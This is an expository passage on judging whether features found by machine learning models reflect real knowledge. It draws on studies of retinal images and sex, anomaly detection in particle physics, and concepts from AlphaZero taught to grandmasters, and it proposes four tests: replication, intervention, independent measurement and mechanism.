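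Once people can measure a feature, they can check what else it correlates with, but these correlations are easy to misinterpret. Yamashita and colleagues combined their 42 measurements into an index from 0, the most masculine retina, to 1, the most feminine. Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57. This gap mostly reflected sex, since 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women did, but it could be mistaken for an effect of smoking on the retina. Within each sex, smokers and non-smokers had nearly the same average, with 0.34 against 0.36 for men and 0.65 against 0.64 for women.

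Yamashita and colleagues propose sex hormones as a deeper cause. They report that the accuracy of predictions for schoolchildren rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 to 73.1% three years later, when puberty begins, though they also cite 63.2% for children of the younger age. The evidence from adults is weaker. Women with high blood pressure had slightly more feminine retinas, the opposite of what they expected if female hormones protect against it. They then divided the women at 50, the average age of menopause in Japan, and found the difference only in the older group, where they could attribute it to the loss of that protection. They offered this explanation after dividing the data, so it needs a fresh test, and when they put all the factors into one regression, only sex was related to the index. The shape of the eyeball remains the better-supported mechanism, but it explains only the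 vessels.

### Obstacles to naming a feature

The retina was a favourable case because doctors already had words for discs, vessels and angles. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt consider what happens when scientists lack such words. They discuss the network that could no longer detect a hypothetical particle after physicists removed the information about its mass.

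This mass is not something a detector records. Physicists calculate it from the total energy $E$ and total momentum $p$ of the fragments that the particle leaves behind, in units where the speed of light is 1:

$$m^2 = E^2 - p^2.$$

Two photons of 62.5 units of energy each, flying off in opposite directions, have total energy $E = 125$ and total momentum $p = 0$, so $m = 125$. Two photons of 88.4 units each, flying off at right angles, have $E = 176.8$ and $p = 125$, so $m = 125$ again. We can use the concept of mass to see that the same kind of particle could have produced both pairs, even though the readings differ.

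A graph of how often each mass occurs has a bump where there is a particle. To remove the bump, the physicists weighted each simulated collision by one divided by the graph's height at that collision's mass, which flattened the graph. Boge and de Regt point out that the graphs of other quantities hardly changed in one of the simulations, so someone without the concept of mass might not have noticed that anything was missing.

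Physicists have also tried to find new phenomena without specifying in advance what they would look like. They train an autoencoder on pictures of ordinary particle showers. This network compresses each picture through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. A shower that it rebuilds badly may come from something new. Farina and colleagues tested this method by treating showers from top quarks as the new phenomenon, and it worked even when those showers made up as much as a tenth of the training pictures.

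Finke and colleagues then swapped the roles, training the network on top-quark showers and testing whether it could flag ordinary ones. It did worse than picking at random. Top-quark showers have more structure and more bright pixels, so they are harder to rebuild whatever the network was trained on. The apparent detector of new physics had probably been responding to complicated pictures. The unusual pictures in the first test were also the complicated ones, so the network passed it in the same way that the brightness rule passes on the invented tank photographs.

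Finke and colleagues tried to repair the method without bringing in physics, for example by smearing out the brightest pixels, but mostly failed. Fraser and colleagues found that different settings suited different kinds of anomaly, so nobody could choose the best ones without a signal in mind. Boge and de Regt call this a trade-off between robustness and freedom from theory. Physicists can make the search reliable by tuning it to roughly what they expect to find, but then the results are no longer very surprising. Boge and de Regt suggest running many searches, each tuned to a different theoretical possibility, and admit that this gives up hope of automatic discovery.

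Isolating a feature does not yet make it a scientific concept. De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and one sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing the full calculation. The concept of mass allows this kind of inference. A physicist who hears that a particle is heavy knows at once that low-energy collisions will not produce it. An unnamed direction in a network's activity supports no such inference, because it has no connections to other concepts.

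Boge and de Regt see teaching as a possible remedy. Krenn and colleagues have proposed a test in which a machine teaches a theory to a person, and a referee then questions both. Barman and colleagues would have the referee ask what happens, why it happens, and what would happen if things were different. Boge and de Regt expect this to require combining language models with other networks, and they say such work is at an early stage. But researchers have already tried a simpler form of teaching in chess, without explanations.

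### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It still came to represent much of what people know about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the program's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for chess knowledge in the program that people did not have.

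They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that explains why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. Before it moves, the program searches through possible continuations. Write $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ for the network's activity $t$ moves into the continuation it chose, and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ for the activity at the same depth in one that it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that uses as few units as possible and satisfies

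$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ > \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \quad\text{for every } t \le T,$$

so that the concept is more strongly present all along the chosen line. They reversed the sign for plans that avoid something. To favour advanced ideas, they took positions in which AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless, and they filtered these in two stages. For each candidate, they collected other positions that satisfied the same condition. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, and counted the candidate as teachable if the student improved. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

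The second stage tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and again from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both stages.

Both filters are a little less strict than they sound. Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was better chess in general. The novelty score shows that an idea is unusual in the games people have played, but not that no player has thought of it.

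Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
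| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles cannot have a standard error below about 0.32. With the larger error, the gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but by a much narrower margin.

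It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely with such strong players, who look for strange moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles could have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks, but there are few world champions available to form a second group.

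In a puzzle used to teach one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen, and later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The plan works because the pawn has moved. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. Anyone can check this with a chess program.

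In another puzzle from the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear what the two puzzles have in common. They roughly describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses to improve one's pieces, and they give a graph that links it to familiar concepts such as control of space. The player who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Barman's referee would get some good answers about what to play, and probably about why a given move works, but nobody could yet state the idea that unites the puzzles.

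### Four tests, with snow and brightness as examples

These cases suggest four questions to ask about an unfamiliar feature before treating it as knowledge about the world. Snow in the wolf experiment and brightness in the invented tank photographs are useful for testing the questions because the correct answers are already known.

**Replication with other instruments and at other sites** comes first because it can be done without knowing what the feature is. Korot and colleagues did not know how their model predicted sex, but they could still show that it worked at another site. The snow classifier would fail this test if the new site had wolves on grass, and the brightness rule would fail if the weather there was unrelated to whether tanks were present. But both would pass at a site with the same flaw, such as a second park where someone photographs wolves in winter and huskies in summer.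 Swapping the roles, as Finke and colleagues did, is an easy way to find such a flaw when no suitable site is available.

Changing only the feature in a picture shows whether the model uses it. Snow and brightness pass this test. The retinal work is weaker here because a grey square over the optic disc hides the vessels, the disc's shape and its colour together. A better test would redraw the vessels at a new angle and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

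The other part of the test is to change the thing in the world and see whether the feature changes with it. If the tank drives away, its outline leaves the picture but the sky stays just as dark. If a husky replaces the wolf, the muzzle changes but the snow does not. Snow and brightness therefore fail the test, even if they accompanied wolves and tanks in every photograph ever taken. Researchers cannot change a patient's sex chromosomes, so Dieck and colleagues instead studied women with Turner syndrome, who are naturally missing all or part of one X chromosome.

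**A measurement that people can make without the model** lets them check a feature directly. People can see snow by eye and measure brightness with a light meter, but being easy to name and measure does not make a feature scientific. A zoologist could count how often wolves and huskies stand on snow over a whole year and find that snow separates them badly. The vessel angle can also be measured without the model, although it recovers only part of what the networks can do. AlphaZero's concept cannot be measured this way, because only the network's activity determines which positions belong to it.

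A mechanism should connect the feature to the thing it predicts. Cloudy weather explains why the photographs with tanks are dark, but the weather depended on the day they were taken and had nothing to do with tanks. Cold habitats explain why wolves often stand on snow, but also why huskies do. The shape of the eyeball is a better mechanism for predicting sex from retinal images, because it differs between the sexes and bends the blood vessels.

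The tests do not have to follow this order strictly. Physicists could remove the mass from their data only because they could already measure it, so the third test often has to come before the second. The first three tests also cannot replace the last. The asthma rule could hold at every hospital, and anyone can check a patient's record for asthma, but doctors saw that the rule was dangerous because they knew it resulted from the intensive care that asthma patients received.
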